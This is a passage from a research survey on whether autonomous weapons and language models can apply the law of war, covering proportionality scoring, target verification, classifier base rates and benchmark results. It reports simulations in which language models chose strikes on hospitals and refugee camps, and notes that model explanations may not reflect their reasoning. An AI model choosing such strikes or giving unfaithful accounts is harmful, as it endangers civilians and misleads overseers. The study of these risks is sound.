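| Expected harm, ignoring results with a probability of 2 per cent or less | 3 | 0.99 |
| Expected civilian welfare, if Civ = 1 / IH | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The middle row follows from a cut-off in the model, which includes only results with a "reasonable chance" of happening. Zurek and colleagues also suggest leaving out extremely unlikely results if the calculation is too slow. A cut-off of 2 per cent would exclude the destruction of the clinic. Even a much lower cut-off could exclude a disaster if the software divided it into many separate results, each with a tiny probability.

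The bottom row comes from averaging Civ instead of IH. When harm rises from 1 to 200, 1 / IH falls only from 1 to 0.005. The disaster therefore barely lowers B's average, and B appears three times as good for civilians as A. The article leaves the exact formula for Civ open, but any score that flattens out as harm grows will have a similar effect. It is safer to average the harm first and then convert the result, if the software needs to convert it at all.

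A and B would still look alike even if the harm were averaged correctly. A designer could also limit the probability of very great harm, for example by rejecting any strike with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm above 100. The software would then reject B. Someone would have to justify both numbers, and the weapon would need a great many tests to show that its predictions are accurate enough to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred.

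Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common view that an attacker must meet a fixed threshold of certainty. They argue that such a threshold neither matches how armed forces select targets nor properly balances humanitarian concerns with military necessity. In their view, the acceptable level of uncertainty depends on the whole situation. The 2023 article cites them in support of considering uncertainty, but it uses a single number as its cut-off. A designer could vary that number with the situation, but the software would then need another rule for doing so.

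Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2024) returned to the problem in *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices*, a position paper on how to combine the uncertainty of every attack with the evaluation of its results. *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations*, by other researchers, instead uses Bayesian belief networks, which represent how the probability of one fact depends on others. One network classifies an attack as proportional or disproportional, and another assigns it a degree of proportionality. Such a network can show how uncertain its classification is, but someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

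Predictions also go out of date. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives the example of a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target and may strike hours or days after activation, miles from its launch point. The road past the clinic might be empty at dawn and full of patients by nine. Zurek and colleagues intend their software to run continuously and update its decision when new information arrives. This would help if the sensors detected the patients and the aircraft could still abort the strike.

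One simulation suggests that uncertainty can upset both sides of the comparison. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) models a team of people and AI carrying out a proportionality assessment. The team could start with a lawful balance, but that balance was fragile in highly uncertain surroundings. Military advantage fell sharply below zero, while collateral damage stayed high despite a limit on the system's autonomy. The advantage fell partly because the simulation tied it to human authority, so the result reflects that model more than real operations. Still, it shows that negative advantage can arise in a simulated assessment, and a programmer who used the 2022 ratio would have to guard against it.

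### Where the scores come from

Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues tested part of the group's approach in *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), which combines a formal model with an experimental check of a system that controls a military device's compliance with the law. The 2023 article cites experimental work on some of its legal tests, but describes the main difficulty as producing the scores, since the software can easily compare them once it has them. A set of functions that the article calls Φ produces the scores.

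Each function takes a predicted result, such as "launcher destroyed, two civilians injured, clinic windows broken", and returns a number for one value. The article does not specify these functions but suggests two ways to obtain them. A programmer could write a formula based on the weapon, the number of soldiers and civilians, and the objects nearby. Zurek and colleagues say current systems already use such formulas. Alternatively, people could score many examples, and a machine-learning program could learn to predict the scores they would give new cases.

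Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but Zurek and colleagues doubt that there is one right way to compare the death of a farmer with that of a health worker, or the loss of a museum and its art with the loss of a hotel where civilians are staying. If the enemy's high command met in either building, two reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack. Both decisions can be lawful, because the legal standard is what a reasonable attacker would have done in the circumstances. Software with a single set of scores and a single p would turn one of these defensible judgements into a fixed rule.

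Other disagreements concern the law itself. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child must count for more than the same harm to an adult. An annotator who follows their view will score a strike on a target near a school differently from one who does not. A program trained on both sets of scores might learn an average that neither annotator would defend, without anyone having explicitly decided how much a child's life should count.

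Less serious disagreements between annotators can also change the outcome. In the original example, the missile strike Y had an advantage of 4. If an annotator had given it 6, its ratio would have been 0.33, and the minimisation rule would have favoured Y over the bomb. The ratio depends on how many times as useful one attack is as another, and people scoring military advantage from 1 to 10 may disagree about that even when they agree on which attack is more useful.

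Advantage also depends on what the commander wants to achieve. A bridge may be a valuable target for an army trying to stop an enemy advance but a poor one for an army that plans to cross it tomorrow. In the 2022 design, the module that scores results receives the commander's goals as an input. The 2023 design drops that input but still gives the module information about the general state of operations. If this information doesn't include the plan to cross the bridge, the software may overrate an attack on it.

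The choice of Φ also affects human control. A commander could score the predicted results personally, which would keep a human involved in the most difficult judgement but might take too long when a launcher is about to fire. If the software scores them automatically, people still influence the scores by writing the formulas or labelling the examples. Zurek and colleagues ask whether such indirect influence counts as human control, but leave the question for future research. Such influence would be weak control over a strike on the launcher, because the annotators might have finished their work years earlier without knowing that the clinic existed.

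They also left to future work an experiment on whether suitable scoring functions can be obtained at all. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a talk given in Brussels in June, Kwik (2026) still listed the broader difficulty of translating the law into concrete specifications among the risks, together with the law's dependence on context.

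## Whether distinction and proportionality can be computed

Even with scoring functions that every commander accepted, a critic could object that the patrol aircraft's data don't establish whether the vehicle near the clinic is a launcher, or that no number can express how many civilian lives a launcher is worth. A more radical critic might say that no program can settle every moral question, however good its data. These objections need different answers. Better sensors might identify the vehicle, but they would not make it easier to weigh lives against launchers. If it were proved mathematically that no program can always find the right answer, no progress in engineering would change that.

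### Facts that depend on context

The ICRC uses the example of a civilian stealing rifles from an army base to show that a person's legal status can depend on intentions. If he means to sell the rifles, he is a thief and nobody may attack him, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and loses his protection while he does so. A camera could film him carrying the rifles out but could not record his intention.

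Surrender raises similar problems. States disagree about the meaning of a raised white flag, which complicates a rule that looks easy to code. Belgium and France read the flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle to raise his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious or gesture incoherently from pain. They may also move towards the enemy to get treatment, which could look like an attack.

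The status of objects can change too. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to take soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a military objective only for as long as that use lasts. A weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may strike a truck of the same model that is carrying a family out of the area. Tanks, warships and military radars are much easier to identify as military objectives, because they are military by nature and few civilian objects resemble them.

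These examples show that a single image often doesn't contain the relevant facts, but software might obtain them from other sources, such as intelligence reports that a particular truck had been carrying soldiers all week. People also find such cases hard, as the ICRC acknowledges, and a pilot watching the same video would know no more about the man with the rifles. The objection is therefore strongest when a weapon has less information than the people it replaces.

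### Verifying one particular target

Attackers have a legal duty to verify their targets as far as is feasible. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target is a military objective in law
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the other steps were about, which Sari calls individuation

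The duty applies to a particular person or object, not to a category. Rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but as Sari notes, that doesn't help determine whether an object detected by a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. For the same reason, a designer can't treat everything inside a "kill zone" as a target. The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal rejected that kind of argument in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, holding that the character of an area did not make attacks there lawful and that civilian and military had to be distinguished case by case.

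How far a machine can apply the principle of distinction depends on what it detects. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area and listens for enemy air-defence radars. Before launch, people decide that such radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The weapon then finds a matching signal and dives at its source, or aborts if the radar stops transmitting. The signal it detects also defines the category of target, so the machine has little to interpret.

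Sari contrasts this with a more ambitious weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises targets with deep learning. The operator normally assigns the bomb a target before release, but Sari's version searches an area by itself for mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, and chooses among those it finds. It would recognise them by learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. If it kept learning in flight and adjusted its own target profiles, it might also change the legal classification people had made beforehand. The patrol aircraft resembles this weapon more than it resembles the Harpy, because a long tube on a tilted frame is only indirect evidence of a rocket launcher.

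A programmer also needs to know how certain the identification must be. Sari's survey of military manuals and commentaries finds no common standard:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1987 commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
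| United States | Honest belief in good faith, not mere speculation |

Only the Norwegian standard translates easily into a number, anything above 50 per cent. Sari, like Schmitt and Schauss, thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the harm an error would do.

The duty is one of conduct, so a mistaken strike does not by itself prove a violation. States negotiating the Protocol rejected a stricter draft that would have required attackers to ensure that every target was military. Sari argues that a machine can also apply the legal presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Whether that level is reasonable depends on how the people responsible set it and whether they correctly understand what the machine's confidence measures.

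### A good classifier in a town full of civilians

Confidence figures can badly mislead when lawful targets are rare. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 100 are fighters. A weapon's classifier recognises 95 per cent of the fighters and mistakes only 2 per cent of the civilians for fighters. It therefore labels 95 fighters correctly but also labels 198 of the 9,900 civilians as fighters. Of the 293 people it would treat as targets, about two-thirds are civilians.

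The classifier's error rates are the same in every row of this table:

| People in the area | Fighters it labels as fighters | Civilians it labels as fighters | Share of these labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 fighters, 5,000 civilians | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 fighters, 9,000 civilians | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 100 fighters, 9,900 civilians | 95 | 198 | 68% |

A developer who tested the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians could truthfully report that 98 per cent of the people it labelled as fighters were fighters. In the town, only 32 per cent would be, which fails even Norway's standard. To reduce the share of wrong "fighter" labels in the town to 5 per cent, the classifier could mistake only about one civilian in 2,000 for a fighter.

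A second sensor could help greatly if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it had the same error rates and both sensors had to agree, they would label about 90 fighters and 4 civilians as fighters. But a civilian carrying a metal pipe may cause both sensors to err for the same reason. If the second sensor repeated half of the first one's mistakes about civilians, both would still label 99 civilians as fighters, and more than half of the labels would be wrong. A designer therefore has to measure how often both sensors make the same mistake.

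The same arithmetic applies to identifying vehicles. It also applies to human lookouts, so it doesn't prove that machines are worse than soldiers. Because of this arithmetic, a test result from one place can't be applied to another without an estimate of how many lawful targets the second place contains, and an army may have only a rough idea of how many fighters are hiding in a town.

Realistic test cases would help, and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research has produced a large collection. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems), by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, offers scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, both in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. It deliberately gives no legal conclusions. Earlier research by the institute had found that many disagreements about how the law applies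 to these weapons are older disagreements about the law itself. A developer can therefore test a weapon on the scenarios, but each government has to decide which responses are lawful, so two weapons could pass their own governments' tests and still treat the same person differently.

### What numbers do to a judgement

Proportionality would be difficult to compute even if the aircraft had every relevant fact. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have expected excessive harm. According to the 1987 commentary, commanders have "a fairly broad margin of judgment". Many legal scholars conclude that proportionality is a qualitative judgement, which commanders make in good faith by drawing on training, experience and similar cases. These scholars think that replacing it with a calculation changes the decision, often for the worse.

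Their historical case begins with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in the Vietnam War to score villages on matters such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked objective but rested on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports, and they gave a poor picture of what was happening in the villages. The mistake of relying on what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest became known as the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary of the time.

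Later software estimated the civilian harm from a strike, but it often left out secondary explosions and the longer-term effects of losing services such as electricity. US forces also used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values". If a strike was likely to kill more civilians than the cut-off, reportedly 30 in some operations, a more senior officer had to approve it. The cut-off was supposed to determine who approved a strike, not whether it was lawful. Critics fear that officers nevertheless came to see any number of deaths below it as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

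Numbers can also distract from precautions. If the limit is ten deaths and the estimate is eight, an officer may stop looking for alternatives, even though waiting an hour might reduce it to two.

This history is a good reason to distrust numerical limits, but it doesn't show that commanders who avoid numbers kill fewer civilians. Vague standards also leave room for bias. Zając (2023) points out that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of the attacks they favour and to value their own soldiers' lives above those of foreign civilians. A pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may also lower the estimate of harm to fit the limit. Software has no such motive, although it can reproduce the biases of the people who built it.

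### Making the judgement beforehand

Zając writes about the ethical principle of proportionality but uses the law's wording. Zając divides a proportionality judgement into estimating civilian harm, assessing military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Different people or programs can do each part. Software already estimates blast damage, which Zając describes as "physics, not ethics". Zając agrees with the critics that software without human-level understanding can't decide what is excessive. This premise about machines' abilities could become outdated, but the proposal doesn't depend on it, because Zając asks whether people can make the judgement for the weapon ahead of time.

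The simplest option is to use the weapon where there are no civilians. This would cover almost all targets in the air, many at sea, and some on land, for example in deserts or fortified zones. Elsewhere, designers could program the weapon to abandon any attack that would cause more than negligible civilian harm. Because an uncrewed aircraft puts no pilot at risk, it can wait longer or fly closer than a crewed one would, so it might often avoid the harm altogether. Sari accepts this approach but warns that it would severely limit a weapon's usefulness, and that damage to civilian objects is harder to avoid than harm to civilians.

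For an important target chosen in advance, a commander can decide before launch how much harm would be excessive. On arrival, the weapon estimates the harm and compares it with the commander's limit. Human pilots already fly missions on similar terms. The limit has to be recent, and how quickly it goes out of date depends on the target. In Zając's examples, a railway link that matters to enemy supplies will probably matter just as much tomorrow, but a building may stop being the key to the enemy's defences within an hour.

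Zając's most controversial proposal is a "price tag" for each type of target. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying an ordinary tank in a particular sector. The weapon could then attack tanks that nobody knew about when it took off.

The legal scholar Marcus Wagner argued that nobody can determine the value of destroying a radar in advance. Zając replies that commanders who fire artillery or torpedoes already have to make such judgments in advance, because these weapons take time to reach their targets. Louise Doswald-Beck, another legal scholar, said that nobody can state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając accepts that no exact number exists, but thinks reasonable people can agree on clear cases, for example that killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank would almost always be excessive, while killing one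 usually would not.

This reply is stronger than it first appears, because commanders can set a price tag low enough that no reasonable colleague would object, without having to find the exact point where harm becomes excessive. The philosopher Adil Haque goes further than the law and argues that soldiers should attack only when the harm is clearly proportionate. Zając believes weapons used in these three ways could meet that stricter standard too.

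Zając also argues that price tags would make weapons cautious, because they include only the general value of destroying a tank and leave out any extra advantage in the particular battle. But the general value can also be too high, for example when a tank is broken down or abandoned, or when its crew is about to surrender. Zając acknowledges these cases and expects commanders to allow for them.

A fixed limit on civilian deaths is also unsafe if the program ignores the chance of misidentifying the target. Suppose commanders would accept up to two civilian deaths to destroy a launcher, and a strike would kill one bystander. A simple program would approve it. But suppose there is only a 60 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher, and that it is otherwise a lorry with two civilians inside. The expected number of civilian deaths is then 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8. The expected military advantage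 is only 60 per cent of what the commanders assumed, so a limit reduced in the same proportion would be 1.2, and the program should hold fire.

If a fleet destroys 20 launchers at a limit of two civilian deaths each, it may kill 40 civilians without anyone having considered that total. Zając suggests that commanders could program the value of later targets to change as the weapons destroy earlier ones. Commanders would still need to review the running total. The per-target limits would also matter more than the old cut-off values did, because a strike above the cut-off went to a senior officer, while a strike below the limit would go ahead without anyone looking at it.

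### The case for human assessment

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks, but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. It holds that the legal categories call for judgements about values and context that no formula can fully capture. It therefore demands that users assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon.

Nobody could do that in a busy town, so the ICRC wants strict limits on the duration, area and targets of such weapons' use. It also wants to confine them to situations without civilians, where Zając's price tags would rarely be needed. If several loitering weapons attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to consider what each strike contributes to the whole, but unrelated strikes need separate assessments.

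Sari finds a contradiction in this position. When the commander activates the weapon, he or she has no particular target to classify yet. If only a human may make that classification, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, and the ICRC does not claim this. Sari concludes that machines may carry out parts of the legal assessment if they can meet the standard the law sets for people. The Protocol places the duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but Sari finds nothing in it that dictates which instruments they use. Where people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible normally requires that they be involved.

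The ICRC could reply that a commander can sometimes judge every possible strike in advance. If an army has surveyed a small patch of desert and knows that every radar there belongs to the enemy, the commander can make a judgement about those particular radars without knowing which one the weapon will strike. That judgement holds only while the area stays unchanged, and on a road past a clinic it could be out of date within minutes. Sari's objection is therefore weak for small, stable areas but strong for the places where armies would most want a weapon to select its own targets.

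### A proof about a railway switch

Some decisions may be impossible for any program to make, even with complete facts and agreed values. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tried to prove this with variations on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about diverting a runaway vehicle. In most variations, either there is no right choice or it depends on something the agent can't know. In the last, there is a right choice and the agent can know everything it depends on.

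An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot guard must detain her if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. She hands over the complete source code, and nothing depends on chance. There is one right decision for any software she might deliver, but no program can find it in every case.

The proof starts from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever:

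1. Suppose a program H could always answer this question correctly, for any program and any input.
2. Write a program D that reads the text of another program and asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

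Englert and colleagues then connect this result to the switch:

4. Take any program B and any input for it. Write switch software that receives a signal of some length n and runs B for n steps.
5. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it keeps the train on the safe track. It always finishes quickly, so it never gets stuck in an endless loop.
6. Some signal will endanger the workers if B eventually stops, and no signal will if B runs forever. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which step 3 showed to be impossible.

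In the military version, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of some road convoys. Armed drones land on suspicious vehicles, read the software, and must destroy a convoy if and only if its software is malicious. By the same proof, every such drone will make a mistake or fail to reach a decision in some cases.

The proof is correct, but it covers every possible program and signals of unlimited length. If an autopilot can receive at most 100 bits before the convoy arrives, there are about 10³⁰ possible signals, and a checker could in principle try them all. At a billion a second, this would take about 40 trillion years, so the limit is computing time. Good checkers avoid most of that work when the software has a simple structure. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial.

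A drone could also avoid ever recommending force against harmless software by trying the signals in order and recommending force only after finding one that causes a crash. This would work even with no limit on the length of the signals. However, the drone could never confirm that harmless software is safe, and it might find a dangerous signal too late. For a weapon that holds fire by default, the theorem therefore implies that some threats will be missed, not that attacks on innocent people are unavoidable.

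Englert and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the problem. Producers of intelligent machines would have to supply a proof, which a computer can check, that their software meets its specification. Checking a finished proof is far easier than analysing an arbitrary program. An authority could then keep autopilots without such a proof off the road.

The theorem doesn't show that human judgement is better, either. Englert and colleagues make no claim about what a human guard could do. A guard who follows any fixed written procedure faces the same limit as the robot, and nobody has shown that human intuition can correctly judge every possible program. The law of war requires feasible verification, not perfect results. Englert and colleagues worry that a government might cite the theorem to excuse a war crime as a "provably unavoidable" malfunction. The theorem would be a bad excuse for a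 weapon that mistook a lorry for a launcher, because that mistake has nothing to do with the halting problem.

Most of the legal tests that researchers have coded are easy to decide once the software has its inputs. A borderline proportionality question about what is "excessive" may have several answers that reasonable commanders could defend, unlike the robot guard's question, which has one right answer that no program can always find.

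### The same launcher in three places

Suppose the launcher is in a desert that the army has searched and closed to civilians. Nobody has to weigh civilian lives, so the argument that numbers distort judgement hardly applies. Most vehicles there are military, which keeps the share of wrong identifications low. A coded rule could work here if the army has tested the classifier on similar vehicles in similar conditions and the area stays closed. The aircraft would still need a way to recognise a surrendering crew.

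Zając's price tags become relevant on a road near the front that carries mostly military traffic and an occasional civilian car. They are defensible if commanders set them low and renew them often, and if the software reliably counts the people nearby and allows for the chance that the target is a lorry. The ICRC would still object because civilians are present. The critics of quantification would be right to worry if officers started treating the limit on civilian harm as an allowance and stopped looking for safer ways to attack.

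The case for human judgement is much stronger beside the clinic. Lawful targets are rare there, patients come and go, and the value of destroying the launcher depends on whether it is about to fire at a town. Sari lists three options for a weapon that finds its target only after activation: it can send its information to a person who decides, apply the legal tests itself, or break off the attack. Asking a person is best if the radio works, there is time, and the person gets more than a label and a blurred picture.

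If the enemy is jamming the radio and the launcher is seconds from firing, no human can make a fresh judgement. Sari would let the aircraft attack if it could verify the target well enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC answers that nobody should have activated such a weapon near a working clinic.

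## Norms given to language models in plain words

All the designs so far depend on somebody turning the law into formulas, thresholds or scores. A developer can instead give a rule to a large language model in ordinary English and let the model interpret it in each case. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) does this for a military checkpoint. Its rules of engagement include the following, slightly shortened:

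- **ROE-01:** Use no violent force until sensor evidence confirms hostile intent.
- **ROE-05:** An operator's instructions cannot override these rules.
- **ROE-08:** If noncombatants may be present, only observe and report.
- **ROE-10:** If intent is ambiguous, keep to defensive monitoring.

The software looks up the rules relevant to a situation and adds them to the model's instructions. A judging model then checks the decision against those rules.

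Rules written in plain words can use terms such as "hostile intent" and "ambiguous" without defining them in advance. A model trained on text may recognise a waved shirt as surrender even though no rule mentions shirts. A lawyer can read the rules without training in logic, and an officer can change one quickly.

But no one can check whether the model derived its decision from the rules. An investigator can repeat a rule engine's derivation, while a language model's explanation is more generated text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Priorities are also weaker, because a program enforces the ranking in a set of formal norms, whereas ROE-05 is a sentence that the model may or may not follow.

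The answers can also change when the wording changes, and even when the wording stays the same. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reports overall accuracy of about 50 to 57 per cent for leading models on questions about the right to water, with large differences between repeated runs. On questions with fixed answers, the models were worst at detecting violations of obligations. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) identifies exceptions within exceptions as another weakness. The law of war has many of these. For example, civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, but regain it if they surrender.

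A language model given a rule in plain language interprets it during the mission, whereas a programmer who codes "near" as 500 metres has interpreted the rule beforehand. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that language-model agents increasingly displace human involvement through this ability to interpret and their capacity to act on their own initiative.

### Reciting the law and choosing targets

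Language models are good at recalling the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. In one question, an attack would bring a significant military advantage but would probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that it may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. The wrong answers forbid all civilian deaths or allow any number. A model can answer correctly without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, but an autonomous weapon would have to decide that.

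*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) instead examined what models choose in a simulated air war. The same model controls all six unnamed countries over 14 turns. On each turn, a country can take up to three actions from a list of 30 that includes diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with the conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

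There were four measures:

- **Civilian target rate:** the average number of strikes on civilian targets per run. These appear to breach the principle of distinction.
- **Dual-use target rate:** the same figure for targets with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations. Such strikes may be lawful but need careful assessment.
- **Mean harm:** the average expected number of civilian deaths per civilian or dual-use strike.
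- **Maximum harm:** the expected deaths from the worst such strike in each run, averaged over the runs.

Each kind of target has a fixed death toll, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5 deaths and a hospital as 210.

| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
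| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes. The models' choices became more dangerous as the war went on, with mean harm rising from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

A run can contain 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets less than 2 per cent of the time. That is still alarming, because the list named targets such as a refugee camp and a hospital, so no model had to recognise one from a blurred picture.

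The mean harm figure can fall even when the expected death toll rises. A model that bombs one hospital has a mean of 210 expected deaths. If it also bombs 20 bridges, the expected death toll rises to 310, but the mean falls to about 15. The harm measures also exclude civilians killed in strikes on military targets.

Drinkall measured the tendencies of off-the-shelf models but did not compare runs with and without the law of war in the instructions, so the experiment can't show how much a plain-language rule would help. The models are also old now, with GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 dating from 2024 and Gemini-2.5 from 2025.

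In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and included legal dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. The compliance score is how often a model's recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied.

| Model | Compliance | Refused to answer |
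|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% | 2.9–5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27 per cent. Models that identified the relevant constraint more often also complied more often, which suggests that many violations occurred because the model overlooked the constraint. Asking the models to reason explicitly also helped.

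The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the results don't predict how models would perform on ordinary missions, and developers have since released stronger models. The marking is another reason for caution. Three of the tested models also acted as judges, following checklists that military lawyers had written. For proportionality, the checklist compared expected advantage with expected harm on the basis of past cases, which is the formal version of the rule that the instructions had left out.

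### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

DARPA wants tests that apply regardless of the software a weapon uses. Its ASIMOV programme, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons. DARPA (2024) named seven contractors and promised that the work would be public. The programme is to last 24 months, in two phases (Keller, *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*). Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

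Two papers by contractors' teams show how such measurements might work. Neither names ASIMOV, but one credits DARPA and the other the US Department of Defense. Lockheed Martin is also a contractor, so the readiness levels it developed with Arkin probably come from ASIMOV too.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test framework from a team that includes the contractor Kitware. The framework divides five principles, such as "responsible" and "governable", into 135 things that a simulator can measure. A language model turns a written scenario into simulator settings, and other software generates thousands of variations.

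Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles, it depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. The easiest of these conditions sets the difficulty, so that a drone never gets credit for more than it has shown it can do. A flight through the thickest fog at noon therefore has a difficulty of only 10. Much of this "ethical" difficulty is how hard it is to see, though the framework can also vary the number of bystanders.

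Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. It was good at recognising enemies and civilians and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in easy conditions, and they conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. The drone could recognise bystanders but failed to take them into account, a fault that a constraint like those in Arkin's governor might have corrected.

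However, a drone's score can rise when it fails a test. In a worked example, a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. In a second run it fails the easiest test. The program leaves out the failed test, so the score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure reflects the failure by falling from 100 to 66 per cent, but a commander who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

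The other paper deals with weights. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, want a simulator to choose how much weight to give each value, without asking a human every time. Their example compares the use of a weapon in two scenarios. The first scores 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. Three formulas derive weights from how much the scores vary:

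| Method | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Difference from the other value | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

The preferred scenario depends on the formula. The second method favours proportionality because the expert's estimate of its variation was further from the data, which isn't a moral reason. Akay and colleagues accept that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the options. This makes sense for sorting test cases, but they also suggest a use in weapons, where it could mean that civilian deaths matter least when they are unavoidable. The data were random samples standing in for a simulation, so the example shows only how the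 arithmetic works.

### A translator in front of a rule engine

Hybrid systems are meant to combine the flexibility of a language model with the checkable derivations of a rule engine. The model turns a text or scene into formal facts, and the engine applies the rules to them. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes such a system for the British Highway Code. A vision-language model marks each statement in a list about the road scene as true or false, and a logic program uses these values to check whether a planned action complies with the Code. The results are also used as feedback to train the driving model, much as the judge's signals were for Alcaraz's taxi.

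On the patrol aircraft, such a model might report "vehicle is a launcher: true" and "working clinic nearby: true". An incorrect report would still lead to a wrong decision, so the translation error rate matters a great deal.

Tax law provides a measurement. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, report earlier results by Jurayj and others, who asked models to calculate the tax owed in written cases. A model either answered directly or translated the case into Prolog, which did the calculation. The system gave no answer if the translated program failed a check. The figures are percentages of cases answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered:

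| Method | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 56 / 44 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| Prolog, without human-coded rules | 75 / 15 / 10 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| Prolog, with human-coded rules | 68 / 7 / 25 | 50 / 2 / 48 |

In the last row, humans had written the tax rules and Prolog applied them mechanically, so the wrong answers should come from errors in translating the cases. These undetected errors affected 7 per cent of all cases for o3 and 2 per cent for GPT-5, or about 9 and 4 per cent of the cases that received an answer. GPT-5 made far fewer mistakes this way than when it answered directly, but it left nearly half the cases unanswered.

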